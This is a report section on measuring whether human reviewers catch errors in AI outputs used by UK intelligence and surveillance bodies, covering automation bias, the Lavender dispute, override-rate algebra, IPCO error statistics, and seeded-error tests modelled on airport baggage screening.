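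Suppose an agency's old software gets 100 of every 1,000 translations wrong and its reviewers catch 80 of those errors. New software gets only 10 wrong, but the reviewers now check less carefully and catch four. The agency is better off, because six errors get through instead of 20. But the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 40%, so an official who still called human review a strong safeguard would be relying on its record with the old software.

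### What the reviewer never sees

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Most of the numbers above concern errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission because their participants always received advice before they could correct an answer.

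Intelligence triage causes a more severe kind of omission than most experiments could detect. A radiologist can still look at the mammogram when an AI gives no warning, but the analyst in the invented case never opens the 11,940 messages that the software ranked below the top 60.

Suppose 80 of the 12,000 messages matter, and the software puts 50 of them in the top 60. The analyst correctly keeps those 50 and discards the other ten. An inspector who read all 60 messages would find no mistakes in her work, but the agency has still missed 30 of the 80 important messages (38%). More training, more time or a second analyst wouldn't help unless someone also looked at messages the software had ranked low.

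A reviewer can confirm that every sentence of an AI summary matches the original and still not notice that the summary left out the paragraph in which the source admitted to guessing. She would have to read the whole original to find the omission, but the agency may have bought the software to save her that reading.

### Weak authority and shared responsibility

A reviewer who spots an error must still be able to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its conditions for real oversight that overriding the machine should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". If an agency judges its analysts by how many messages they clear in a shift, each message they send to a linguist counts against them. This effect has less experimental evidence behind it than automation bias does, because laboratory participants' careers aren't at stake.

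Giving a reviewer the authority to override an AI isn't enough to ensure that errors are corrected. Some American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial, and judges can freely depart from them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that judges frequently overrode recommendations for release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

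*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that when a human and an AI shared responsibility for an error, people assigned more of it to the human, even when they were that human themselves. This might encourage care, but the participants already knew that an error had occurred. An analyst has to suspect an error before she can feel responsible for it.

*Don't blame me* (2026) raises a related worry about fairness. If a system restricts what its overseers can do, they have less control over the outcome and may become scapegoats when something goes wrong.

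Adding more reviewers may not help much. In the study of rare targets, pooling several people's judgements generally reduced misses, but not in the condition where individuals missed more than half of the targets. In that case, a majority vote can make misses more likely. If three independent reviewers each have a 60% chance of missing an error and decide by majority vote, they will miss it about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If a single objection is enough to stop the process, they will miss it about 22% of the time (0.6³).

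The officials who handle a warrant application all rely on the analyst's account, so their reviews are not independent. Each can also reasonably assume that someone before them had checked the translation.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of superficial review concerns Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to identify people in Gaza as targets for air strikes. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine published testimony about it from six intelligence officers (Utrecht University has a summary). According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and its list of suspected militants reportedly reached 37,000 names. The officers said that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, and that reviewers spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. According to The Conversation,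 one officer would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and called the approval a "rubber stamp". The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

If all those figures were right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants, and one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. Confirming that a target was a man could catch some errors, but it could not show whether he was a militant.

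The Israeli military denied that its officers worked this way. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", according to The Washington Times (2024), and said analysts had orders to examine each target independently and verify that a strike would be lawful.

Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. An investigation published in the NZ Herald confirmed that Lavender used a percentage score to predict whether a Palestinian belonged to a militant group, and that it could quickly generate large numbers of potential targets for the army. The investigation also described a procedure in which an analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target list. Several officers had long been concerned about the technology.

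Lavender existed and the procedure for using it included a human check, but how long analysts spent on that check is still in dispute. Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that it took only seconds "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. None of these accounts includes logs of how long analysts spent on each name, which could settle the dispute.

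If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the more important human decision before any individual review, when they chose how much uncertainty to tolerate. An analyst could then follow the rules and still approve many wrong targets. An inspector who only measured how long analysts spent on each review would miss the effect of the commanders' decision.

Shereshevsky points to another problem that a reviewer of single cases can't see. He imagines a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Each strike might pass a careful review, but the total destruction would be far greater than anyone had considered when the army was limited to the targets its analysts could find.

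### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms and concluded that they assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, which most research suggests they can't. Officials then feel safe using a system they would otherwise have rejected. The rules also shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

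In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man solely because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the software's suppliers blamed its users. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the department should never have used the system, even with more careful detectives.

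Green would require an agency to justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. An intelligence agency couldn't publish many of these justifications, but it could give them to a commissioner or inspector-general. That would keep the requirement for evidence but lose the public approval Green wants.

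His argument also applies well to intelligence. The UK's "opportunity" test for intelligence data doesn't assess whether anyone could have spotted the error. Similarly, the Canadian spy agency's assurance, "always subject to human review", can reassure people about a tool without telling them how well it works.

But Green's survey predates the widespread use of language models, and his strongest examples are systems that judge people, such as risk scores and face recognition. He says that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This seems right for a tool that helps decide who goes to jail. It is less persuasive for translation, where every tool makes mistakes and the message might otherwise go unread. The newer experiments also suggest that review can work, since the cadets resisted wrong advice in more than nine cases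 out of ten, at least when they could see the answer for themselves.

### When review works better

People do better when they commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It may explain some of the differences between experiments. The cadets and the pathologists both made their own judgements first, and wrong advice changed relatively few of those judgements. But the physicians who accepted well-cited errors had also answered unaided first, so the method doesn't always work.

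A medical trial, *AI Consilium* (2026), suggests that whether AI gives the first or second opinion may matter less for overall accuracy. Doctors improved under both arrangements, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

The evidence on training is promising but thin. West Point's cadets did well, though their training may not be the reason, and Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a modest background in AI were the most easily swayed, so a short introductory course could backfire. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases where the machine is known to be wrong. An analyst could, for example, practise on mistranslations her own software made.

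Evidence is mixed on whether AI explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies and doesn't prove that the explanations caused the gain. In another trial that *AI Consilium* describes, visual explanations did not protect clinicians from systematically biased advice. In the Israeli experiments, more information made soldiers more willing to approve the machine's recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are good.

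One possible reason, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph on why the software chose the word "device" would give the analyst additional fluent text to believe. A button that played the two seconds of speech in question and showed the other possible meanings would make the check quicker, though she would still need to know the language.

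Good review also takes time. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A linguist who translates a message before seeing the machine's version loses most of the time the software was supposed to save, so no agency will do this for every message. An agency could do it for the few sentences that end up in warrant applications, where a mistake can lead to someone's phone being tapped and a second translation would take only a few minutes.

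## Measures taken from case records and error reports

An agency that gives its analysts time to check translations still needs to know whether they use it. The easiest evidence to collect is in records that its computers can keep automatically, such as who opened a recording, for how long, and what that person changed. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, IPCO's outside experts wrote a report in 2021 on metrics that could help people judge proportionality, intended partly as a plan for further research. Measuring what human reviewers do should be easier than measuring intrusion, because much of it only requires counting.

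### What an agency can count

An agency could calculate the following from its logs and error reports.

| Measure | What to count | Out of | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | AI outputs that a person checked before anyone used them | All AI outputs that the agency used | A link from each output to its review and to the report or decision that relied on it |
| Override rate | Outputs that the reviewer rejected or changed | All reviewed outputs | The original output, the final version and the reviewer's decision |
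| Median review time | The time that half of the reviews fall below | Reviews with a recorded start and finish | Times when the reviewer opened and closed the output and its source |
| Share of impossibly fast reviews | Reviews shorter than the time it takes to read or play the source | Reviews with a recorded start and finish | The same times, plus the length of the document or recording |
| Reasons given | Overrides with a specific reason | All overrides | A reason for each override |
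| Escalation rate | Outputs that the reviewer sent to a linguist, specialist or supervisor | All reviewed outputs | Who received the output and what they decided |
| AI-related error rate | Reported errors in which an AI output played a part | All AI outputs that the agency used | Error reports that state whether AI was involved and identify the output |

Review coverage depends heavily on what the agency counts as an output. If the agency in the invented case counts only the translations that its analyst quoted in reports, coverage could be 100%. But the software also ranked all 12,000 messages, and the agency relied on those rankings when it left 11,940 unread. If the agency counts rankings as outputs, coverage is 0.5% at best. The agency also has to decide what counts as a check. A click on "approve" is weak evidence that the analyst checked an output, and a log entry showing that the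 analyst played the recording is better evidence.

A median review time can hide many rushed reviews. Suppose an analyst needs at least four minutes to check a message properly, and out of 100 reviews, 55 take five minutes and 45 take ten seconds. The median is five minutes, but in 45% of the reviews she didn't have time to play the recording. The agency should probably calculate the percentage of rushed reviews only for outputs she approved, since she can reasonably reject a garbled translation after one line.

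Fast approvals are good evidence of a problem, but a slow approval may only mean that the analyst left the file open while she answered email. If managers set a four-minute minimum, they give analysts a reason to do this. Inspectors would do better to use review times to choose which files to examine.

Recording why analysts change the software's output helps to separate serious corrections from cosmetic ones. If analysts changed 200 translations in a month and 150 of those changes only corrected spelling, the override rate greatly exaggerates how often they disagreed with the software about meaning. IPCO has started to collect similar information about its own work. In 2024, it refined its case system for communications data to better record why its staff return applications.

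Escalations are hard to interpret without their outcomes. If analysts send a linguist 40 translations out of 1,000 and she corrects 30, the analysts are probably good at spotting doubtful translations. If she corrects only two, they may be sending her the wrong ones, and nobody has rechecked the other 960.

### What an override rate can hide

Officials may be tempted to cite the override rate as proof that their reviewers are paying attention. A little algebra shows why it isn't.

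Suppose reviewers check N outputs. A share q of these is wrong, which makes qN wrong outputs, and the reviewers override a share d of them. This share is the detection rate. The other (1 − q)N outputs are correct, and the reviewers override a share f of those by mistake, which is the false override rate. The total number of overrides is qdN + (1 − q)fN. Dividing by N gives:

Override rate = q·d + (1 − q)·f

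An agency can read the left-hand side from its logs, but its logs alone don't contain any of the three quantities on the right.

Now suppose that reviewers check 10,000 outputs, 300 of which are wrong, and make 200 overrides. The result depends on where those overrides fall.

| Where the 200 overrides fall | Wrong outputs caught | Detection rate | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs missed |
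|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong outputs | 200 | 67% | 0 | 100 |
| At random | 6 | 2% | 194 | 294 |
| All on correct outputs | 0 | 0% | 200 | 300 |

The override rate is 2% in every row. In the first row, the formula gives 0.03 × 0.667 + 0.97 × 0, and for random overrides it gives 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.02. An agency that published only the 2% could have reviewers who catch two-thirds of the software's mistakes or reviewers who do no better than chance.

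If the agency estimates f and then solves for d, a small mistake in f has a large effect on d when errors are rare. With the same 2% override rate and 3% of outputs wrong, reviewers catch about 50% of errors if the false override rate is 0.5%, but only about 34% if it is 1%.

Trends in the override rate have the same problem. Suppose that in one year the software gets 3% of outputs wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 0.2% of the correct outputs. The override rate is then about 2%, and reviewers miss 120 errors per 10,000 outputs. The next year, the override rate falls to 1.1%. The software may have improved and now get only 1.5% of outputs wrong, in which case reviewers who catch the same share of errors miss 60 per 10,000 outputs. Or the software may be no better and reviewers may now catch only 30% of its errors, in which case they miss 210. The agency's managers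 would see the same fall in overrides either way, and would prefer the first explanation.

An override rate can still reveal poor review. Each error that reviewers catch counts as an override, so the share of errors they catch can't exceed the override rate divided by q, the tool's error rate. If a tool gets 10% of its outputs wrong and reviewers override only 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. The agency needs a rough estimate of the tool's error rate, which it could take from the tests it ran before deployment, although real recordings may be harder than test ones.

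Having a linguist recheck the overrides would be a quick improvement. In the example with 10,000 outputs, she would find that all 200 overrides were justified if the reviewers were skilled, but only about six if they were acting at random. At four minutes each, this would take her a little over 13 hours. She still wouldn't know how many errors were left among the 9,800 outputs the reviewers accepted. To find that out, the agency would need a test with known answers or a fresh review of a sample.

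A detection rate applies only to the outputs that people check. If reviewers check 75% of outputs and catch 67% of the errors in them, they catch about half of all errors (0.75 × 0.67), assuming errors are equally common in checked and unchecked outputs.

### Reading an approval rate

The rates at which judges approve requests are ambiguous in the same way. In Britain, for example, legal professional privilege protects confidential communications between people and their lawyers. If an authority obtains privileged material through covert powers and wants to keep it for any purpose other than destroying it, the authority must inform IPCO. A Judicial Commissioner considers the material and how the authority would use and handle it, then decides whether the public interest in keeping it outweighs the public interest in confidentiality.

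In 2024, the judges approved 141 of 144 requests to keep such material (98%) and refused three. Between 2018 and 2024, IPCO approved 853 of the 872 requests it received, also 98%. The annual approval rate never fell below 96%, even though the busiest years had more than twice as many requests as the quietest.

As with warrants, the low number of refusals could mean that authorities bring only strong cases or that the judges accept whatever they see. If only three of the 144 requests deserved refusal and the judges refused all three, their detection rate would be 100%. If 14 deserved refusal, the same three refusals would give a detection rate of at most 21%.

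Neither reading is obviously right, but IPCO could publish figures that would help to decide between them:

- How many requests did authorities withdraw after a judge or a member of IPCO's staff asked a question?
- How many did they amend, for example by asking to keep two pages instead of 20?
- How often did the judge impose stricter handling conditions than the authority had proposed?
- What were the reasons for the refusals?

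A 98% approval rate would be compatible with tough scrutiny if, for example, authorities withdrew 15 requests and narrowed another 40 after IPCO's questions. The rate would be more worrying if they withdrew and amended none, but it still wouldn't prove that scrutiny was weak, because the authorities' own lawyers might have stopped the bad requests earlier. Judges asked questions in 93 cases in 2024, but IPCO doesn't break these down by power, so a reader can't tell whether any concerned privileged material.

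The override rate in IPCO's communications data work depends heavily on what counts as an override. In 2024, IPCO staff rejected 65 applications outright and sent 29,129 back for more work. The override rate is about 0.02% if only the rejections count, and about 9%, roughly 450 times as high, if the returned applications count as well.

Readers can also miscalculate an approval rate by using the wrong count of authorisations. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) lists three counts for communications data from IPCO's report for 2025. Authorities submitted 349,097 applications, IPCO authorised 316,961, and there were 346,998 authorisations in total. Dividing IPCO's authorisations by the applications gives an approval rate of 91%. Using the total instead would wrongly give 99%, because, judging by IPCO's notes for 2024, the total includes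 authorisations that never passed through IPCO. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told a conference that authorities had authorised more than 350,000 requests, but EconoTimes could not establish how his figure related to the others.

### How British authorities report errors

The UK has a legal procedure for reporting mistakes in the use of covert powers, and the resulting figures are the nearest public equivalent to an error count for AI-assisted decisions. The authorities that use these powers report most of their errors themselves. When IPCO's inspectors find a possible error, the authority investigates it and then reports it formally. For communications data, an official code gives authorities five working days to submit a report. IPCO looks at how the error affected people's rights and whether it exposed a weakness in the authority's safeguards.

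IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* explains the two main legal terms, "relevant error" and "serious error". A public authority makes a relevant error when it fails to comply properly with certain legal requirements that the Judicial Commissioners oversee, and the error is of a kind described in a code of practice. A relevant error is serious if it has caused someone significant prejudice or harm. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a breach of a person's human rights is not enough by itself to make an error serious.

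The Commissioner must tell the person affected about a serious error if that is in the public interest. The person can then apply for redress to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about covert surveillance.

Few errors reach this threshold. IPCO identified eight serious errors in 2018. Jacques (2022) wrote in *Report published on use of covert powers* that IPCO carried out 29 investigations in 2020 and found significant harm in four cases. All four began with an attempt to identify the customer behind an internet address, and three involved the uploading of indecent images. In such cases, a wrong address can lead police to accuse an innocent person of a crime.

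IPCO found no serious errors in 2024, although it investigated nine potentially serious ones involving communications data. In each, police were trying to reach someone in crisis and went to the wrong address because of an administrative mistake. The Commissioner decided that the people at those addresses had not suffered significant harm. EconoTimes reports that four errors met the definition of a serious error the following year.

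A rise from zero to four serious errors a year may be due to chance. If such errors happened independently at an average of two a year, about 14% of years would have none and about 14% would have four or more.

The total number of errors is much larger. The intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, with 203 from MI5, 116 from GCHQ and 14 from MI6. There were also 1,730 reportable communications data errors, about 0.5% of authorisations, mostly made by the police and other law enforcement bodies. IPCO says most of these happen when someone swaps a digit or letter in a phone number or similar identifier, and that people usually notice before it causes harm.

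### Whether the reports record AI

The published error tables have no category for AI. They sort the intelligence agencies' errors by the power involved, such as interception or the use of informants, and communications data errors by who made the mistake and what kind it was. An AI-related error could easily be in these tables without anyone outside the agency recognising it. Suppose speech software mistranscribes one digit of a phone number, and an officer copies the number into an application. IPCO's table would presumably include this among the 405 cases in which an applicant gave an incorrect identifier, and a reader would take it for a typing mistake.

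Until 2022, the tables for the intelligence agencies had a row for "systems" errors. MI5 reported 13 of these in 2019, and GCHQ reported 13 in 2020. Since 2023, IPCO has distributed systems errors among the other categories. This makes technical causes harder to track, though it may suit lawyers, who need to know which power an authority misused.

A deeper problem with the legal definition is that an agency can be badly wrong without breaking a rule. If the analyst in the invented case follows every procedure and still misses the mistranslation, her agency may obtain a lawful warrant against the wrong person. It might never report a relevant error, because everyone complied with the law. Martin reported that a GCHQ method had linked innocent people to terrorism, which shows how serious such a mistake can be, yet IPCO treated the episode largely as a case of intelligence being wrong. It isn't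 clear whether any of the four serious errors that year came from this method.

Mistakes by companies can also fall outside the definition of a relevant error. In 2024, IPCO learned that a telecoms company had been giving authorities records that contained anomalies. The fault affected every police force and most other law enforcement agencies to some degree. It did not qualify as a relevant error because it lay in the company's retrieval process, so IPCO's involvement was limited. IPCO satisfied itself that nobody had suffered harm and approved a safer way to request data during the repairs. An agency that bought a faulty AI model would be in a different position, because it chose the model and decided how to use it, but it might still argue that the mistake was the supplier's.

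Parliament may not need to change the law to fill these gaps. The intelligence agencies have already agreed to report some breaches that the Act's error rules don't cover, including breaches of the government's rules on detainees held overseas. They record these in the same way as errors under the Act. IPCO could seek a similar agreement on harmful mistakes that involve AI. It could also add questions to the error form asking whether an AI output contributed to the error and whether a person had checked that output first. The answers would give inspectors a list of cases in which human review had failed.

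Records of near misses would be useful too. IPCO encourages authorities to record mistakes they find in communications data applications before submission, though the code doesn't require it. A justified override is also a near miss, since the reviewer has caught a mistake before it did any damage.

Checks on internet addresses could also be measured. A 2017 Home Office strategy requires "peer reviews", in which colleagues check the work before anyone acts on it. IPCO believes that these reviews, when done diligently, can greatly reduce or even eliminate the risk of a serious error. If forces published how many mistaken addresses the reviewers caught and how many they missed, the public would have a rare measure of how well human checks of technical information work in practice.

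### When more reported errors are a good sign

The intelligence agencies' reported errors rose by half, from 222 in 2023 to 333 in 2024. This rise doesn't by itself show that the agencies became more careless, because the number of reported errors depends on both how many errors occur and what share of them someone finds and reports. If an agency makes 500 errors one year and finds and reports 20% of them, it reports 100. If it makes 400 the next year and finds and reports half, it reports 200, twice as many as before, even though it made fewer errors.

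Stricter auditing may explain why MI5 recorded more errors. The biggest increase was in errors involving bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of personal information, mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. Staff have to record a justification when they examine these datasets, and MI5 had begun to audit the justifications more strictly. These errors rose from 43 to 113, and most were typing mistakes. MI5's other errors fell slightly, from 100 to 90. At GCHQ, errors in bulk interception and bulk hacking rose from 38 to 75, which IPCO attributes to better reporting by staff and more internal reviews.

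MI5 also discovered that it had failed to remove access to a surveillance camera when its authorisation ended. It then reviewed its procedures and found ten more cases in which cameras had kept taking pictures for too long or staff had cancelled an authorisation late. An agency that corrected only the first mistake would have reported one error instead of 11.

A rise in recorded errors can reflect real failings. The National Crime Agency's errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47 in the same year. Part of the increase came from the agency's own investigations, which uncovered old problems as well as current ones, but IPCO also blamed poor training and a failure to follow guidance. The rate showed no sign of falling by the end of 2024, and the Commissioner raised the matter with the agency's head as one of "substantial concern".

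To tell the two situations apart, a reader would need to know how thoroughly each agency had checked for errors. If MI5 audited 2,000 justifications in 2023 and 10,000 in 2024, for example, its 43 and 113 errors would come to 21.5 and 11.3 per 1,000 audited, a clear improvement. If it audited the same number both years, either errors became more common or the auditors became better at spotting them. The date of each error would also help, because an investigation that uncovers five years of old mistakes can inflate the current year's count. So would knowing who found each error, because an agency has a bigger problem if inspectors keep finding mistakes its managers missed than if it finds its own.

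Some errors come to light only by chance. In one 2018 case, the Home Office overlooked a legal requirement to ask a judge to review an urgent warrant. According to IPCO, the Home Office noticed only when the agency tried to renew the warrant. An agency might also discover that it mistranslated a call only because a prosecutor later needs a certified translation. Most intelligence never reaches a prosecutor, so its errors would stay hidden.

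Self-reporting also depends on candour. In its report for 2024, IPCO praised a "strong culture of reliable self-reporting" among the authorities it oversees. Seven months after publishing that report, IPCO released the findings of the Agent X investigation, which identified "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. Both statements can be true, because it is much easier for an officer to report a mistyped phone number than to report that the agency has misled a court. An analyst would also find it hard to report having approved 500 translations without opening them.

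### Complaints

Most public services can learn about their mistakes from the people they harm, but people under secret surveillance usually can't report errors. In its report for 2018, IPCO acknowledged that in most cases the person affected by an error doesn't know that it has interfered with their privacy. The Commissioner informs people only about serious errors, so he informed no one about the errors from 2024.

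Someone who suspects an error may be unable to confirm it, even after complaining to a regulator and going to court. In November 2023, a man named Horsfall asked the Commissioner whether anyone had reported errors involving the disclosure to police of his calls with his lawyers. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny it. He complained to the data protection regulator, which decided that IPCO had met its obligations. He also asked the courts to review IPCO's answer. A court twice refused him permission to bring a claim, the second time because he had not shown that the answer was irrational or unlawful. IPCO's caution is understandable, because telling people whether an error affected them could reveal who was under surveillance.

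Agencies should still count complaints, and record how many the tribunal or an oversight body upheld and whether AI was involved. A justified complaint can lead inspectors to a fault they would otherwise have missed. Inspectors can learn almost nothing from a low number of complaints, because people affected by a fault may not know about it. The innocent travellers whom officers stopped because of GCHQ's mistake knew they had been stopped, but could hardly have known to complain that the method for finding suspects was flawed.

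### Corrections and how long they take

Since the people affected rarely complain, an agency has to learn more from the mistakes its own staff and customers find. One useful measure is how many intelligence reports it corrected or withdrew because of an AI error, per 1,000 reports that relied on AI. This requires the date and reason for each correction, and a list of everyone who received the original. As with reported errors, an increase could mean that reports got worse or that the agency corrected them more honestly.

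IPCO has corrected its statistics more than once. In its report for 2019, IPCO said that the previous year's figures for communications data errors were wrong, and gave a corrected total of 104 for the intelligence agencies. According to IPCO's *Correspondence*, it later found that a chart of communications data applications for May to July 2025 had wrongly left out many of them, and it published a new chart with a notice explaining the mistake.

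An intelligence report is harder to correct because its contents are copied into other records. By the time a linguist discovers that "device" meant a household appliance, the mistranslated sentence may be in a warrant application, another agency's database and a border watch list. The agency should therefore measure how long it takes to find an error, and how long it then takes to correct the original and every copy, timing each separately.

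A Home Office case that did not involve AI shows how error reporting can fail. On 2 October 2024, the Home Office replaced a border information system with Helios, which includes watch lists. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected inaccurate records in real time. Helios users could not change records themselves and had to ask the owner of the original data to do it. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), there was no dedicated way to make such a request. Staff also had instructions not to include personal information when they reported a mistake, which made it nearly impossible to identify whose record was wrong.

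In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. Inaccurate information led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. The ICO says a temporary reporting system was introduced on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch.

The number of requests would have been a poor measure of Helios's accuracy. If staff had given up after the first ten days, the number would have fallen to zero, and a manager might have thought the records were improving. The Home Office admitted that some staff may not have reported mistakes because they didn't know how. An agency that introduces an AI tool without an obvious way to report its errors could get a low error count for the same reason.

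Average correction times can mislead as well, because an agency can calculate them only for errors it has corrected. Suppose it knows of ten errors, has corrected four of them in about five days each, and has left six open for at least six months. The median is about five days for the corrected errors but at least six months for all ten. An agency should report the number and age of its open cases with the average, so that it can't improve its figures by fixing the easy mistakes and ignoring the rest.

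## Testing reviewers with known errors and blind second reviews

An agency's logs can't show how many errors its reviewers miss, but the agency has two main ways to estimate the number. In a seeded-error test, it plants errors among the outputs it gives reviewers. In a blind second review, it asks someone to redo a sample of real cases without seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's decision.

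The ICO's *Human review*, guidance on using AI with personal data, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as a way to check that reviewers make a real contribution. This is similar to testing reviewers with known errors. The exercises are optional, but the ICO expects organisations to set a sample size, a target accuracy and a tolerable error rate.

### Fake threats in real luggage

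Many airports test the people who examine X-rays of luggage by projecting a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The system records every fake she catches or misses. At many airports, EU rules require screeners with low scores to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

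Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores with their results on 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fake images also caught more of the smuggled items. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in score.

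Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items but a larger share of the fake images. So a screener who catches 90% of the fakes probably catches fewer than 90% of real threats. Scores also rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 fake images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such problems seem to have only a small effect on scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that they spotted threats more easily when the threats were badly aligned with the other contents of the bag. The researchers estimated that without such images the airport's miss rate would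 have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

A more serious gap in the airport's system was that it didn't measure false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system counted all rejections together. A screener could therefore score highly by being skilled or by being suspicious of everything.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had incomplete results from its fake images in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014. One of the TSA's covert testing programmes produced pass rates that probably overstated officers' real performance, and the agency hired a contractor to run independent tests. An intelligence agency that marked its own tests could have the same problem, so it would be sensible for an oversight body to choose some of the planted errors and hold the answers.

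### Planting errors in translations

The agency in the invented case could adapt the airports' method to its translations. Its testers would start with closed cases for which they still have the recording and a translation confirmed by two linguists. They would change only the machine's translation, so the analyst could find the error by listening to the recording, as she would with a real one. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has a similar sequence of establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference, and introducing one known change.

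The best errors to plant are ones the software has actually made. The agency's record of overrides is a convenient source, but it contains only errors that a reviewer caught, so a test built from it would be too easy. Errors discovered later, for example when a prosecutor ordered a certified translation, are better. The testers should also vary the errors' severity, from a dropped "not" that can reverse a sentence's meaning to a slightly wrong verb that may not matter.

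Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and tested several AI review systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven that none of them found were all deletions of information. People may do better than these systems, but omissions are hard for them to spot too.

The testers then mix the altered translations into the analyst's normal queue, along with replayed cases that have no planted error. Without the clean cases, she could learn that any message from last month is a test, and the agency couldn't measure how often she rejects good translations. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. If one translation in five is wrong, she will soon get suspicious, and her score will overstate how well she does on an ordinary day. She should know that the agency runs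 tests, but not when it runs them or which messages are part of them.

Before the test starts, someone has to write down what counts as catching an error. If the planted error is the word "device", an analyst who sends the translation to a linguist because that word seems odd has probably caught it, but one who rejects the translation because of a misspelled name has not.

The most important part of the design is removing the planted errors, because a false sentence that reached a warrant application could lead to the surveillance of an innocent person. Each test item needs a hidden label, and the system should block anyone from copying a labelled item into a report, a database or a message to another agency. The system should reveal the test as soon as the analyst approves, rejects or tries to forward the item. Someone outside the analyst's team should also count the items planted and recovered.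 If 12 were planted during a shift and only 11 were recovered, the team should share nothing from that queue until it finds the missing one. Urgent work should contain no planted errors.

A cautious agency could start with an offline copy of the system, where nothing can leak. Analysts would then know they were being tested, but their results would still be useful for comparison. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing neutral conditions with an explicit instruction to audit. If analysts catch 90% of errors when told to look and 50% on a normal shift, they have the skill but lack the time or attention, so more training would probably do little for them.

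### How much a score can tell

Suppose the agency plants 200 errors and its analysts catch 150. The detection rate is 75%, but a different 200 errors would have given a slightly different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. For a proportion p from n trials, one good formula is Wilson's, with z = 1.96:

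(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If analysts catch 150 of 200 known errors, the detection rate is 75% and the interval is about 69–80%. If they catch 15 of 20, the rate is also 75%, but the interval is about 53–89%. An agency with the second result can't tell whether its analysts miss one error in nine or nearly half of them.

Even the first interval is too narrow if analysts differ a lot. Suppose ten analysts each face 20 planted errors, and a tenth of the variation in the results comes from differences between analysts. The 200 answers then carry about as much information as 69 independent ones (200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)), and the interval widens to about 64–84%. Using more analysts, with fewer planted errors each, would narrow it.

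Inspectors should be especially careful with a perfect result. If an inspector draws 100 decisions at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be near 3%, because she would have about a 5% chance of finding none at that rate (0.97^100). In general, if an inspector finds no failures in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. An agency that used 100,000 AI outputs a year could pass this inspection and still have had about 3,000 failures.

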